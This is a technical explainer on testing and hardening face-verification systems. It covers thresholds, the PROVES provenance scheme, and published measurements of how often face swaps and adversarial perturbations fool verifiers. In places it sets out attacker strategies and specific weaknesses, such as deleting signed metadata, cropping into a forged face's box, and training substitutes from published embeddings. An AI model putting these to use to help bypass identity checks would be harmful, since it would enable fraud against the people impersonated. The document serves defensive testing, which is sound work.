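# Testing and hardening face verification against swapped faces and black-box adversarial attacks

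## What a face verifier decides and how it can be fooled

Face verification is the task of deciding whether two face images show the same person, whereas face identification searches a gallery of enrolled people for the best match to a new image. Phones use verification to unlock and to approve payments, border gates use it to check travellers, and online services use it to compare a new customer's selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Almost all current systems use a deep neural network that turns each face into a list of numbers, and they make few mistakes on ordinary photographs. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, report that accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard benchmark, has risen from 97% to above 99.8%.

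Deliberately altered photographs can also fool a face verifier. Face-swap software can put one person's face into a picture of another. A computed change of a few brightness levels per pixel, too faint for most people to notice, can turn a verifier's "no" into a "yes" or the reverse. Testing and hardening a system against such pictures requires knowing how it gets from a photograph to an answer.

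### From photograph to answer

When a customer sends in a selfie, a face detector finds the face and puts a box around it. MTCNN and RetinaFace, both neural networks, are two widely used detectors. An alignment step then locates landmarks, usually five (the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth), and rotates and scales the picture to put them at standard positions. The result is a small square crop, often 112 by 112 pixels. In an example from *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), the whole process reduces a surveillance frame of some 2 million pixel values to an aligned face of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, then to one score.

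Detection and alignment matter a good deal to a verifier's accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz cite a result in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known face network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of the errors. *CipherFace* (2025) cites an estimate that detection accounts for up to 42% of a pipeline's performance and alignment for another 6%. Testing the network only on ready-cropped faces therefore leaves part of the system untested, since an edit that shifts the detector's box can change the answer even where the network alone would have been correct.

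The network turns the crop into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The list has 128 numbers in one version of FaceNet, 512 in ArcFace-type networks, and 4,096 in VGG-Face. Training teaches the network to place images of the same person close together and images of different people far apart. Developers normally scale every embedding to length 1, so that only its direction matters.

The verifier then measures how close the two embeddings, *a* and *b*, lie. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

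c = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. If c reaches a fixed threshold, the answer is "same person". Some systems work with squared distance instead. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark that covers 15 ordinary face networks and two commercial services, use the rule

same person if d = |a − b|² < δ,

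where δ is the threshold. For embeddings of length 1 the two measures carry the same information, since

d = |a|² + |b|² − 2(a · b) = 1 + 1 − 2c = 2 − 2c.

The squared distance ranges from 0 to 4 and falls as the cosine rises. For the public version of ArcFace, Yang and colleagues set δ at 1.432, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.284.

As a toy example of the rule, suppose an embedding has two numbers instead of 512, and the photograph on the identity document has the embedding (1, 0). The verifier receives two selfies, one from the document's owner and one from a stranger.

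| | Embedding | Cosine c | Squared distance d | Answer at δ = 1.432 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's selfie | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80 | accept |
| Stranger's selfie | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.72² + 0.96² = 1.44 | reject |

The stranger's cosine similarity is 0.004 below the threshold. Changing the pixels enough to turn this embedding very slightly towards that of the document photograph would get the stranger accepted.

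### The threshold and its two errors

The operator, not the network, picks the threshold, and every choice trades one error against another. NIST, the US standards institute, which runs continuing tests of face algorithms, says that as the threshold goes up, the share of false matches falls to 0 and the share of missed matches climbs to 1. In the toy example, lowering the cosine threshold from 0.284 to 0.25 lets the stranger in, which is a false acceptance, while raising it to 0.7 keeps the owner out, which is a false rejection. Over thousands of real pairs, the scores of same-person and different-person pairs usually overlap, and when they do, no threshold removes both errors.

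The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login and identity products, sets out its test rules in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). The rules define the false accept rate as the share of transactions with a false identity claim that the system accepts, and the false reject rate as the share of transactions with a true claim that it rejects. A transaction may include several attempts, so these rates are not interchangeable with error rates for single comparisons, such as NIST's.

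Many testers first choose a false acceptance rate they can tolerate, then accept whatever false rejection rate results. The rate they choose varies widely. In a study of demographic differences, NIST used a separate set of mugshots to set its threshold at the value that let through 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks that alter age, pose or expression, follows common research practice and allows 1 in 100, which is more than 300 times as lenient. This difference affects attack results, because a more lenient threshold leaves an impostor less distance to cover and someone trying to avoid recognition more.

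A threshold also does not carry over from one network to another. The best LFW thresholds that Yang and colleagues found for their 15 networks correspond to cosines from 0.16 to 0.46, although all 15 are between 98.2% and 99.7% accurate. Even systems that share the ArcFace design use very different thresholds. The surveillance system in *City Sentinel* (2026) declares a match above 0.35, while *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which looks for missing people in crowds, requires 0.72. Both systems search galleries, where each additional enrolled face adds another chance of a false match. Drishti's developers wanted to balance precision, the share of declared matches that are right, and recall, the share of same-person pairs that the system finds. They measured a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.81 on 200 test pairs. That is enough pairs to strike a rough balance, but far too few to show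 a false acceptance rate near 3 in 100,000.

Shapira and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a false acceptance, but in work on image authenticity the term often means a false alarm about a harmless picture, which is a false rejection.

### Two photographs, or one photograph and its record

An operator can use the same comparison for two different purposes. In the identity check that the FIDO Alliance certifies, the system compares a selfie with the face on an identity document, which it reads from a photograph of the document or from its chip. The two pictures are taken with different cameras, in different light and possibly years apart, so the verifier has to tolerate those differences.

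Image verification asks whether a picture still has the content that it had when a trusted source signed or registered it. Xie, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2021), in *PROVES*, do this by storing the embeddings of the faces in the original and comparing them with the faces in the copy that reaches a viewer. If nobody has tampered with the picture, both sets of embeddings come from the same exposure, and only edits such as scaling or cropping separate them. The threshold can then be much stricter. Xie and colleagues use a cosine of 0.7, a setting at which the owner's selfie in the toy example would fail. (They use other networks than ArcFace, so the comparison is only illustrative.)

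The difference between an identity check and image verification matters most for face swaps. In an identity check, an attacker puts the victim's face into a picture and presents it against the victim's document. If the swap is good, the two faces look alike, and the verifier's "same person" decision describes the pixels fairly but is still a security failure. In image verification, the record holds the original face, so a better swap should make the mismatch clearer.

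### The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget

Attacks on verifiers aim at either impersonation, where the verifier wrongly matches pictures of two different people, or dodging, where it fails to match two pictures of the same person. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging obfuscation. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) adds to both definitions the condition that a human viewer still recognises the person who was in the picture before the attack. Impersonation is the main threat to access control, and dodging is the main threat to surveillance. Impersonation is also the danger in image verification, because a forged face has to match the record of the original one. People who use dodging are not always criminals. *AuraMask* (2026), for example, describes filters that people could apply to their own photographs to defeat face verification.

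With full access to the networks, Yang and colleagues found that impersonation took a smaller change to the picture than dodging on 14 of the 15 networks, under an attack that adjusts the picture in repeated small steps, although they call impersonation the harder goal in general. The threshold is a likely reason. If strangers typically score near 0 and the threshold is 0.284, an impostor has to raise the score by only about 0.28. Without access to the network, experimenters do allow larger changes for impersonation, as the budgets below show.

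Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network, including its gradients, which show how the score responds to a change in each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights. The attacker can compute the altered picture on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the real system. The attacker can also send pictures to the real system and learn from its answers, which is called a query attack. Limiting the number of attempts blocks most query attacks but does not stop a picture that transfers on the first try.

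Real cases often fall in between. Shapira and colleagues also test a "grey-box" attacker, who has the original network but not its hardened version. Kilany and Mahfouz describe a "semi-white-box" attacker, who needs the network only while training a generator of attack images. They also note that designers usually keep their parameters private. This secrecy protects less if the operator started from a publicly downloadable network such as ArcFace, because the attacker's surrogate may then be a near copy of the target.

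The budget limits what the attacker may change. For perturbations, it is usually the largest change allowed to any pixel value, written ε. An ε of 4/255 allows a change of at most four brightness levels out of 255. Xie and colleagues go no higher because they consider larger changes visible. *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (2022) allows 8/255 for dodging and 16/255 for impersonation. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) also limits queries to the system, allowing up to 10,000 for dodging and 50,000 for impersonation. For semantic edits such as ageing, Shapira and colleagues limit how far the attack may move within the internal code of an image generator. At their largest budgets, human viewers also became much worse at telling whether two pictures showed the same person, so a verifier's error there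 is weak evidence that it is faulty.

### Harmless edits, swaps and perturbations

A tester has to keep three kinds of altered picture apart, because the right answer differs.

| | What changes | Computed to mislead the verifier? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign transformation | size, framing, slight rotation, compression | no | the same as before the edit |
| Face swap | whose face is in the picture | not necessarily | reject |
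| Adversarial perturbation | pixel values, by a few levels | yes | the same as before the perturbation |

The amount of pixel change is a poor guide to the kind of change. A five-degree rotation alters nearly every pixel but should barely move the embedding. A perturbation may alter each pixel by only two levels and still move the embedding across the threshold, because the attacker chose the direction of each change for its effect on the score. Attackers can also combine kinds of change. Xie and colleagues consider one who swaps in a new face and then perturbs it until it matches the record of the old one. Semantic edits are visible and natural-looking, like ordinary edits, but attackers compute them against the verifier, as they do perturbations. Masks and replayed videos in front of the camera are a separate problem, which the FIDO Alliance's tests cover as presentation attacks.

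High accuracy on a benchmark such as LFW is weak evidence of resistance to swaps or perturbations, because its pairs contain neither. The people in its different-person pairs weren't trying to pass for one another. The FIDO Alliance notes that such comparisons, which testers used to call impostor trials, do not accurately model how a system behaves when impostors are present, and it defines a separate rate for accepted attacks. Yang and colleagues tested 15 networks, all at least 98.2% accurate. Under the step-by-step white-box attack, the median change needed to fool each network was between 0.8 and 1.8 brightness levels, or one or two in practice, because an ordinary image file stores whole levels. More accurate networks were not reliably more resistant. Impersonation took a change of 0.77 levels against ShuffleNetV1, which was 99.5% accurate, and 0.92 against SphereFace, which was 98.2%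 accurate. Shapira and colleagues found that semantic edits at a middling budget reduced the share of same-person LFW pairs that a network recognised from 99.1% to 70.8%. None of these results covers swapped faces, so a tester has to build a separate set of pairs for them.

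## Specifying which image changes to accept and which to reject

A test pair is useful only if the tester knows the right answer. For an altered image, that answer depends on which edits the operator wants to accept. Training a network before making that decision can be harmful.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that training a network to resist image changes can make it ignore changes that matter. They tested networks that read handwritten digits. One was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images when each pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then altered images within that limit, aiming to make human readers see a different digit. The network agreed with the readers on 60% of the images altered by a program and only 12%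 of those altered by hand.

A pixel-change limit of 0.4 allows a shift of 102 brightness levels out of 255, far more than the four that Xie and colleagues allow. A change of four levels won't make one face look like another to a person. But even a harmless rotation changes nearly every pixel, so a limit on pixel change can't serve as the specification. The specification has to state what content must stay the same, such as who is in the picture and where they are.

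### What a signature can cover

The strictest specification accepts no change. A camera computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the camera signed. Resizing the picture changes the hash, so the check fails.

The main industry standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attaches a manifest to a picture, which is a signed record of where it came from and how it was edited. When the content changes, the editor makes a new manifest with a new hash. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (Perazzo, Mattei and colleagues, 2025) points out that this only works if the editor is trustworthy, since an editor who makes a deepfake can sign that too.

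Perazzo and colleagues' own scheme doesn't require trusting the editor, but it accepts only cropping. The signer divides the picture into blocks as small as 8 by 8 pixels and signs each one together with its row and column. A news site that crops the picture combines the signatures of the remaining blocks into one short signature. Signing the positions and using a new key for every picture prevents a forger from moving blocks around or borrowing them from another picture. The crop has to follow the block edges, and any resizing or recompression that alters the pixels invalidates the signature. Perazzo and colleagues also describe systems in which the editor proves cryptographically that they made only permitted edits. These systems also allow scaling, compression and blurring, but the proofs are large and slow to check.

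PROVES takes a looser approach. Xie and colleagues sign an embedding of each face and its position in the frame, so a copy passes if the same faces are still in the same arrangement. They also sign a label for whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. This tolerates edits that nobody listed in advance, but it replaces an exact check with a similarity threshold, which can wrongly accept or reject a copy.

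### How PROVES signs a photograph

The design has four parties: the camera, whoever edits the picture, the viewer's web browser, and a server called the image notary. The camera registers its public key with the notary before signing begins.

1. The camera signs a hash of the raw pixels and sends the picture and signature to the notary.
2. The notary checks the signature, which shows that the picture arrived unchanged from a registered camera.
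3. A face detector (MTCNN) finds the faces, and the notary discards any box smaller than 0.005 of the picture's size.
4. A face network turns each remaining face into an embedding.
5. The notary signs the embeddings and the corners of the boxes, and records the camera's identity and the date.
6. The notary runs its own verification on the result, because JPEG compression alone can sometimes shift an embedding too far.
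7. The camera stores the signed record in the picture's metadata, the descriptive data that travels inside the image file.

The size limit leaves some people unprotected. If the limit is 0.005 of the image's area, it equals 60,000 pixels in a 12-megapixel photograph, or a square of about 245 by 245. Smaller faces in a crowd would not be recorded, so a forger could replace them without triggering the face check.

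### How PROVES checks a copy

When the browser loads a picture with a signed record, it sends its copy of the picture to the notary. The notary detects the faces in the copy and computes their embeddings. It then matches each recorded face to the face in the copy with the highest cosine similarity, provided that similarity is at least 0.7.

The notary uses the matched pairs to work out how somebody scaled and shifted the picture. If a corner of a face box was at (x, y) in the original, it should now be at

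x′ = s·x + α and y′ = s·y + β,

where s is the scale and α and β are the horizontal and vertical shifts. Each corner gives two equations, so even one matched face gives more equations than the three unknowns. Face detectors don't place their boxes perfectly, so the equations rarely agree exactly. The notary chooses the values that make the sum of the squared errors smallest. Writing the unknowns as w = (s, α, β), the original corners as a matrix P with rows (x, 1, 0) and (y, 0, 1), and the new coordinates as a list p′, the answer is

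w = (PᵀP)⁻¹Pᵀp′.

For each recorded face, the notary then computes where the face should be in the copy, crops the copy there, and compares the crop's embedding with the recorded one. It repeats the comparison over a small range of shifts and marks the face as verified if the similarity reaches 0.7 for any of them.

Suppose an editor shrinks a picture 1,000 pixels wide to 90% and cuts 50 pixels off the left, leaving a copy 850 pixels wide. The original had four faces, and a forger has replaced face D. Faces B and C still match. The left edge of B has moved from 200 to 130 and that of C from 500 to 400, so the distance between them has shrunk from 300 pixels to 270. This gives s = 270/300 = 0.9 and α = 130 − 0.9 × 200 = −50.

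| Face | Left and right edges in the original | Expected edges in the copy | What is there | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 50 | −41, −5 | nothing (outside the frame) | cropped |
| B | 200, 300 | 130, 220 | the same face | verified |
| C | 500, 600 | 400, 490 | the same face | verified |
| D | 800, 900 | 670, 760 | another person's face | suspicious |

The browser draws a blue box around each verified face and a red box around each suspicious one, and reports how many faces the editor has cropped out. Signing or checking typically takes under 2.5 seconds, even with ten faces.

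Cropping at the expected position matters for security because Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the face detector and so might design a forged face that it misses. If other faces in the picture still match, the notary uses them to work out where the missed face should be and examines that spot. The embeddings should differ if the detector finds the forged face, or if the forger causes it to draw the box far off to one side. When the only face in a picture is forged, the notary has no matching faces to work out the position from, and it reports that it could not verify any face.

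### What PROVES accepts and rejects

The accept list consists of the edits in the benign test, which Xie and colleagues applied together, each at a random strength.

| Edit | Range |
|---|---|
| Scaling | 0.85 to 1.15 times the original size |
| Translation | up to 15% of the width and height, cutting off whatever leaves the frame |
| Rotation | up to 5 degrees either way |
| Contrast, brightness and colour balance | a factor of 0.85 to 1.15 for each |

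For the colour adjustments, a factor of 1 leaves the image unchanged. A factor of 0 makes it solid grey when adjusting contrast, black when adjusting brightness, and black and white when adjusting colour balance.

The equations for scale and shift contain no term for rotation. Rotating the image by 5 degrees moves a face 400 pixels to the left or right of the centre up or down by about 35 pixels, which the search over small shifts has to correct for. This is a good reason to keep the permitted angle small. The tested ranges also leave out many changes that are normal in publishing. Xie and colleagues describe reducing and enlarging a picture as benign, but a thumbnail at a quarter of the original size is well outside the range they tested.

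The reject list contains three forgeries: replacing a face with another person's, exchanging two faces within the picture, and removing a face without cropping it out. Xie and colleagues use "swap attack" for exchanging two faces, but in most work on face swaps the term refers to replacement. In each case the forger may also add noise of up to 4/255 inside the face box.

Positions are signed to catch exchanged faces. Both people are still in the picture, so a check on embeddings alone would pass it. Xie and colleagues argue that the reasoning for replaced faces carries over, but a replaced face normally produces no matched pair, whereas exchanged faces produce two pairs with the wrong positions, which distort the fit. For example, if three faces, each 100 pixels wide and 120 high, are in a row with left edges at 200, 500 and 800, and the first two are exchanged, the least-squares scale comes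 out at 0.55 instead of 1. The notary then looks for the third face between about 690 and 740, when it is really between 800 and 900. The picture would still set off an alarm, but the red box would probably be around an untouched face.

Cropping a person out of the edge of a group photograph produces a notice, while painting over them produces an alarm. That is defensible, since newspapers crop pictures every day, but the rule for faces partly outside the frame is risky. The notary tries to verify such a face and, if it fails, counts it as cropped. A forger could replace a face near the edge and trim the picture until the frame cuts into the face's box, and the viewer would see a cropping notice instead of a red box.

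Several other cases need an answer before testing starts:

- **An added face.** The detailed procedure goes through the recorded faces one by one. If a forger pastes a new person into an empty part of the scene, no step compares that face with anything. Yet Xie and colleagues give people placed in compromising scenes as a main reason for the system.
- **A covered face.** In their own illustration, the system ignores a face that something hides, although the rule for removed faces calls for an alarm.
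- **A sabotaged genuine picture.** The threat model covers forgers who want to avoid an alarm. Somebody might instead add faint noise to a real photograph to cause one and so discredit it. This is dodging, and a tester who cares about it has to add it to the list.

### The test on ordinary edits

Xie and colleagues ran the whole process on 754 group photographs containing 3,705 faces, with the threshold at 0.7. They tried two face networks, an Inception-ResNet and a Squeeze-and-Excitation network, each with and without the random rotation.

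| | Inception-ResNet, no rotation | Inception-ResNet, up to 5° | Squeeze-and-Excitation, no rotation | Squeeze-and-Excitation, up to 5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, whole face | 94% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 96.1% |
| Verified, partly cropped face | 5.9% | 7% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Failed | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

These failures are false rejections, although Xie and colleagues call them false positives.

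The rates are low, but they are per face, and viewers see whole photographs. A failure rate of 0.8% means about 30 faces. If each was in a different photograph, 30 of the 754 pictures, or 4%, would have a false alarm. For the Inception-ResNet, the same calculation gives about 4 faces and 0.5% of pictures. A news agency that publishes thousands of group photographs would notice the difference.

The results may also make the system look slightly better than it is. Shifts of up to 15% probably pushed some faces out of the frame. The procedure counts a partly cropped face that fails as cropped, but the results have no row for cropped faces. Xie and colleagues had also trained the networks on pictures with colour, brightness and contrast altered by factors of 0.8 and 1.2, so the colour adjustments in the test were like those used in training.

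An accept list can be unsafe even when its false rejection rate is low. Lee, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor Trigger*, measured how expanding the list affects forgeries. In their system, a publisher adds a faint secret signal to each face before release and keeps a private record of the face's frequency pattern, which describes how coarse and fine detail make up the image. They took 200 released faces and a swapped version of each, and put both through the same processing. For each kind of processing, they set the threshold to refuse about 1% of genuine copies.

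| Processing | Genuine copies accepted | Face swaps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 85 | 99% | 100% |
| One repost (75% size, quality 70) | 99% | 98.5% |
| A repost of a repost | 99% | 63% |
| Crop to the central 90% | 99% | 6% |

A publisher who accepted the crop at that threshold would also accept 94% of the swaps, even though all four kinds of processing look equally harmless when judged by genuine copies alone. These figures don't carry over to PROVES, because cropping badly disrupts a frequency pattern but should affect an embedding much less. They do show why a tester should apply every permitted edit to forgeries as well as to genuine pictures. Xie and colleagues ran their full process only on harmless edits. They tested the face network separately against perturbed impostors (using black-box attacks, among others) and report no measurements for exchanged or removed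 faces.

### What PROVES assumes

PROVES requires complete trust in the notary. It also requires trust in the camera and the person using it, because a genuine signature on a false picture would pass every later check. Xie and colleagues call the contributor's honesty a strong assumption and propose being highly selective about whose pictures the notary signs.

Camera signatures have already failed in practice. In early September 2025, a user showed that the Nikon Z6 III's multiple-exposure function could bypass its C2PA authenticity check, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Nikon suspended the service and confirmed that it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

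PROVES assumes that the notary learns of a stolen key immediately, but Xie and colleagues give two inconsistent rules for what happens next. In one place, the notary refuses all pictures from that camera. In another, it refuses only those signed after the theft and attaches a warning to older ones. Refusing everything discards genuine photographs, while the milder rule requires knowing when the theft took place. An operator has to choose one rule, because the choice determines whether the notary should accept pictures signed before the theft.

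The signed record also has to stay with the image. If the metadata is missing, the notary reports that it has nothing to verify, so a forger can avoid a red box by deleting the record. Honest users lose records too. In tests by Lee and colleagues, screenshots and reposts both stripped the credential that linked a picture to its record. Their system returns a separate "unavailable" result for copies it cannot check, so that a missing record isn't mistaken for a pass or a forgery.

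Finally, PROVES depends on keeping the face network secret. The attacker may read and alter the picture and may know the detector, but has neither the network nor its training data and must train a substitute on other data. This assumption matters because Xie and colleagues found the system vulnerable to an attacker who has the network. The design also reveals information about the network, because the embeddings travel in the picture's metadata, signed but not hidden. Every published photograph therefore gives an attacker some faces and the exact embeddings the network computed from them. With enough photographs, an attacker could train a substitute to imitate the network. Keeping the embeddings on the notary's server would remove this source of training data, though the notary's answers to browsers would still reveal whether each face passed.

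## Testing with swapped faces

Face swapping puts one person's face (the source identity) into a picture of someone else (the target image) and keeps the target's pose, expression and background. A verifier that almost never confuses two strangers can still accept most swaps, because developers train swap software to reproduce the facial features that verifiers compare.

### How a swap model copies an identity

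Early swap programs needed a new model for each pair of people. Korshunov and Marcel (2018), in *DeepFakes*, trained their better models for about 12 hours each, on some 400 video frames. Most current models need only one photograph of the source and can handle people who weren't in the training data. Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ID-Eraser*, list eight swap models that have a separate component for extracting identity. Such models work in roughly the same way:

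1. An identity encoder, often an ordinary face-recognition network such as ArcFace, turns the source photograph into an embedding.
2. Other components measure the pose and expression of the face in the target image.
3. A generator draws a new face from the embedding and those measurements, in place of the old one.

A recent example is the system that Bondurant, Sinha and colleagues (2025) describe in *DiffSwap++*. It blanks out the face in the target image and fills the gap with a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The generator receives the source's ArcFace embedding and the positions of 68 landmarks on the target's face. During training, the developers penalise it by

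L = 1 − c,

where c is the cosine similarity between the ArcFace embeddings of the swap and the source. This penalty is half the squared distance d, so training the generator to reduce it also reduces the distance that a verifier built on ArcFace would measure.

Bondurant and colleagues tested how much of the identity comes from the embedding. They made 1,000 swaps and searched the 1,000 source faces for the closest match to each. After a short training run, the closest match was the right person for 78.8% of swaps. When they trained the generator without the identity embedding, the figure fell to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing. The fully trained model reached 95.1%. They used ArcFace for both training and scoring, so the match rate might be lower if another network scored the swaps.

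### One swap, two kinds of check

The earlier toy example shows how the quality of a swap affects each kind of check. The document's owner had the embedding (1, 0), and a stranger with the embedding (0.28, 0.96) narrowly failed the identity check. Suppose the stranger swaps the owner's face into their selfie. The identity check compares the swapped selfie with the owner's document.

Image verification would apply if the stranger's selfie were a signed photograph and the swap were a forgery of it. The verifier would then compare the swap with the stranger's original face, using the stricter threshold of 0.7.

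| | Embedding | Cosine with the owner | Identity check at 0.284 | Cosine with the original face | Image verification at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good swap | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | accept (wrong) | 0.54 | reject (right) |
| Poor swap | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | accept (wrong) | 0.94 | accept (wrong) |

Both swaps pass the identity check. Image verification rejects the good one but accepts the poor one, which still resembles the original face too closely. That error is serious if people would take the poor swap for somebody else, even though the network doesn't. The full test of PROVES covered only harmless edits, so anyone adopting it should measure how many generated swaps it accepts, including poor ones.

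Some forgeries keep the identity and change what the person appears to be doing. *Face Deepfakes*, a review by Fernando, Priyasad and colleagues (2025), distinguishes face swapping from reenactment, which animates a picture of a person with movements taken from a video, a sound recording or a text. A forger could use reenactment to make a politician's lips match a speech the politician never gave. An identity comparison may well pass the result, since developers build embeddings to stay the same when a person's expression changes. PROVES would have the same weakness if the face stayed in position, because its record contains who is in the picture and where, but not what their mouths are doing.

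Reenactment also threatens identity checks. An attacker with one photograph of the victim can animate it so that the victim appears to blink and turn their head. The verifier would then correctly match the face to the victim, even though the victim is not there.

### How many swaps verifiers accept

For an early measurement, Korshunov and Marcel chose 16 pairs of similar-looking people from a set of videos in which volunteers faced the camera and recited short phrases. They swapped the faces in each pair in both directions, producing 10 videos for each of the 32 people. They made one set of 320 videos with a model that generated faces at 64 by 64 pixels and another with a model that generated them at 128 by 128.

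They enrolled each person with two genuine videos and used the other eight to set the threshold at the point where false acceptances and false rejections were equally common. On genuine videos, both error rates were 0.03% for a verifier based on the VGG network and 0.00% for one based on FaceNet. They then tested the swapped faces at the same threshold.

| Verifier | Swaps accepted, 64-pixel model | Swaps accepted, 128-pixel model |
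|---|---|---|
| VGG | 88.75% | 85.62% |
| FaceNet | 94.38% | 95.00% |

FaceNet was more accurate on ordinary photographs, but it accepted more swaps. Doubling the resolution of the swaps made little difference, although they looked better to people. Pairing people who looked alike probably helped the swaps pass, because the swaps kept the target's hair and head shape. But resemblance alone can't explain the results, since the verifiers almost never confused these people with each other in genuine videos.

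Newer swap models get similar results without specially chosen pairs. *FaceSwapGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used two models, FaceShifter and SimSwap, to put each of 100 source faces into each of 10 target images. It then tested the 1,000 images from each model on three research networks and three commercial services.

| Verifier | FaceShifter swaps accepted | SimSwap swaps accepted |
|---|---|---|
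| ArcFace | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| FaceNet | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| CosFace | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| Baidu | 91.6% | 94.4% |
| Tencent | 95.4% | 97.9% |
| Face++ | 99.3% | 99.9% |

These rates are probably higher than they would be in an identity check, because Wang and colleagues compared each swap with the same photograph used to make it. An attacker would normally work from a photograph found online, while the verifier would compare the swap with the one in the victim's document. Differences in age, lighting and camera between the two photographs would lower the score.

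Luo and colleagues tested five swap models on two of the same services, again comparing each swap with its own source photograph. The average similarity score was 84.03 on Baidu and 76.48 on Tencent, but each company uses its own scale, and the scores are not percentages of swaps accepted. The results show that a swap model can score well without sharing the verifier's network. Three of the five models used identity encoders unlike ArcFace. One of them, UniFace, had the highest score on Baidu and the second highest on Tencent.

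The choice of swap model can greatly change a test result. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured average scores from Amazon's face-comparison service on a scale of 0 to 100. DiffSwap scored 40.5, three other swap models scored about 70, and DiffFace scored 90.5. Bondurant and colleagues also found that DiffSwap copied identity poorly, often leaving the target's face almost unchanged. A tester who used only DiffSwap could conclude that a vulnerable verifier was safe.

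Fernando and colleagues report that both swaps and reenactments fooled face-recognition networks, especially lightweight ones such as MobileNet. They warn that phones, login screens and payment apps widely use lightweight networks.

### Building a test set

The tester should fix the threshold before making the swaps, using genuine pairs and ordinary pairs of strangers. Otherwise the tester can choose a value that stops the test swaps but refuses too many customers. Each swap should be made from one photograph of the victim, and the verifier should compare it with a different photograph of the victim, as in a real identity check. The tester should report a separate acceptance rate for each swap model, because an average would hide the most dangerous model.

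For image verification, the tester has to compare the swap with the original face in the target image. The studies above mostly measure how well a swap matches its source, so their acceptance rates don't show how much of the original face remains. Two swaps with the same score against the source may retain different amounts of it.

The number of victims matters as well as the number of pictures, because swaps made from the same photograph are likely to succeed or fail together. Wang and colleagues had 1,000 swaps from each model but only 100 source faces. If a verifier rejects all of n independent swaps, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true acceptance rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 swaps with no acceptances, ideally from 300 different people.

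Bondurant and colleagues plotted the share of swaps accepted against the share of genuine pictures refused at every threshold, so an operator can see how many genuine pictures would be refused in order to block more swaps. They tested with FaceNet-512, a different network from the one used to train their generator. SimSwap's output kept passing at higher thresholds than that of DiffSwap++, although the researchers found it looked less believable, so a tester shouldn't discard swaps that look bad. The genuine pictures were frames from the same video as the reference, so the share refused would be higher for selfies and documents.

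### Why a stricter threshold or more training is not enough

Raising the threshold stops some swaps but causes more false rejections. In *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured an average ArcFace cosine of 0.534 between SimSwap's output and the source, well above the 0.284 in the toy example. An operator would need a threshold above 0.534 to reject even the average swap.

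Adversarial training can't easily solve the problem either. It trains a network on attacked pictures labeled with their correct identities. This makes sense for a perturbation, because a picture of Anna with a few altered brightness levels is still a picture of Anna.

Suppose Ben has swapped Anna's face into his selfie. If the trainer labels the picture "Ben", the network has to ignore the eyes, nose and mouth and identify him from what is left of his own face, because the crop has already removed most of his hair and surroundings. If the trainer labels it "not Anna", the network has to separate two faces with nearly the same features. It could do that by learning the traces that the generator leaves in the pixels, but it would then be a swap detector and may miss swaps from a generator that leaves different traces. It could also start to separate genuine pictures of Anna from each other,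 which would cause false rejections.

The purpose of adversarial training is clearer in image verification, where it is meant to stop a forger from perturbing the swapped face until it matches the record of Ben's face.

### Swap detectors and capture checks

A swap detector checks a picture for signs of manipulation, regardless of whose face is in it. Korshunov and Marcel tried several, including one that checked for mismatches between the lips and the sound. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where it missed swaps as often as it flagged genuine videos, was 41.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier based on 129 measures of image quality, such as blur and noise, did much better, with an error rate of 3.33% on the 64-pixel swaps and 8.97% on the 128-pixel ones.

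The better detector would have reduced the risk from swaps considerably. Korshunov and Marcel set it to let through 10% of the 128-pixel swaps. FaceNet alone accepted 95% of these swaps, so if the two systems make their errors independently, only about 9.5% would pass both. At that setting, however, the detector also refused 9.05% of genuine videos.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for an account and 10 of them use a swapped face. At this setting, the detector would flag about 9 of the swaps and about 904 genuine customers. An operator that wants to keep those customers needs a second check for flagged cases, such as a video call with a trained employee.

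These figures also come from favourable conditions. Korshunov and Marcel used different people in the training and test videos, but made the swaps in both with the same software. In their review, Fernando and colleagues conclude that most leading detectors perform poorly on generators and datasets they weren't trained on. Swap developers are also removing the errors that detectors can use. Bondurant and colleagues show older models producing phantom eyeglass rims and hollow pupils, which they say DiffSwap++ largely avoids. A tester should therefore keep at least one swap model out of the detector's training data and report the detector's results on that model separately.

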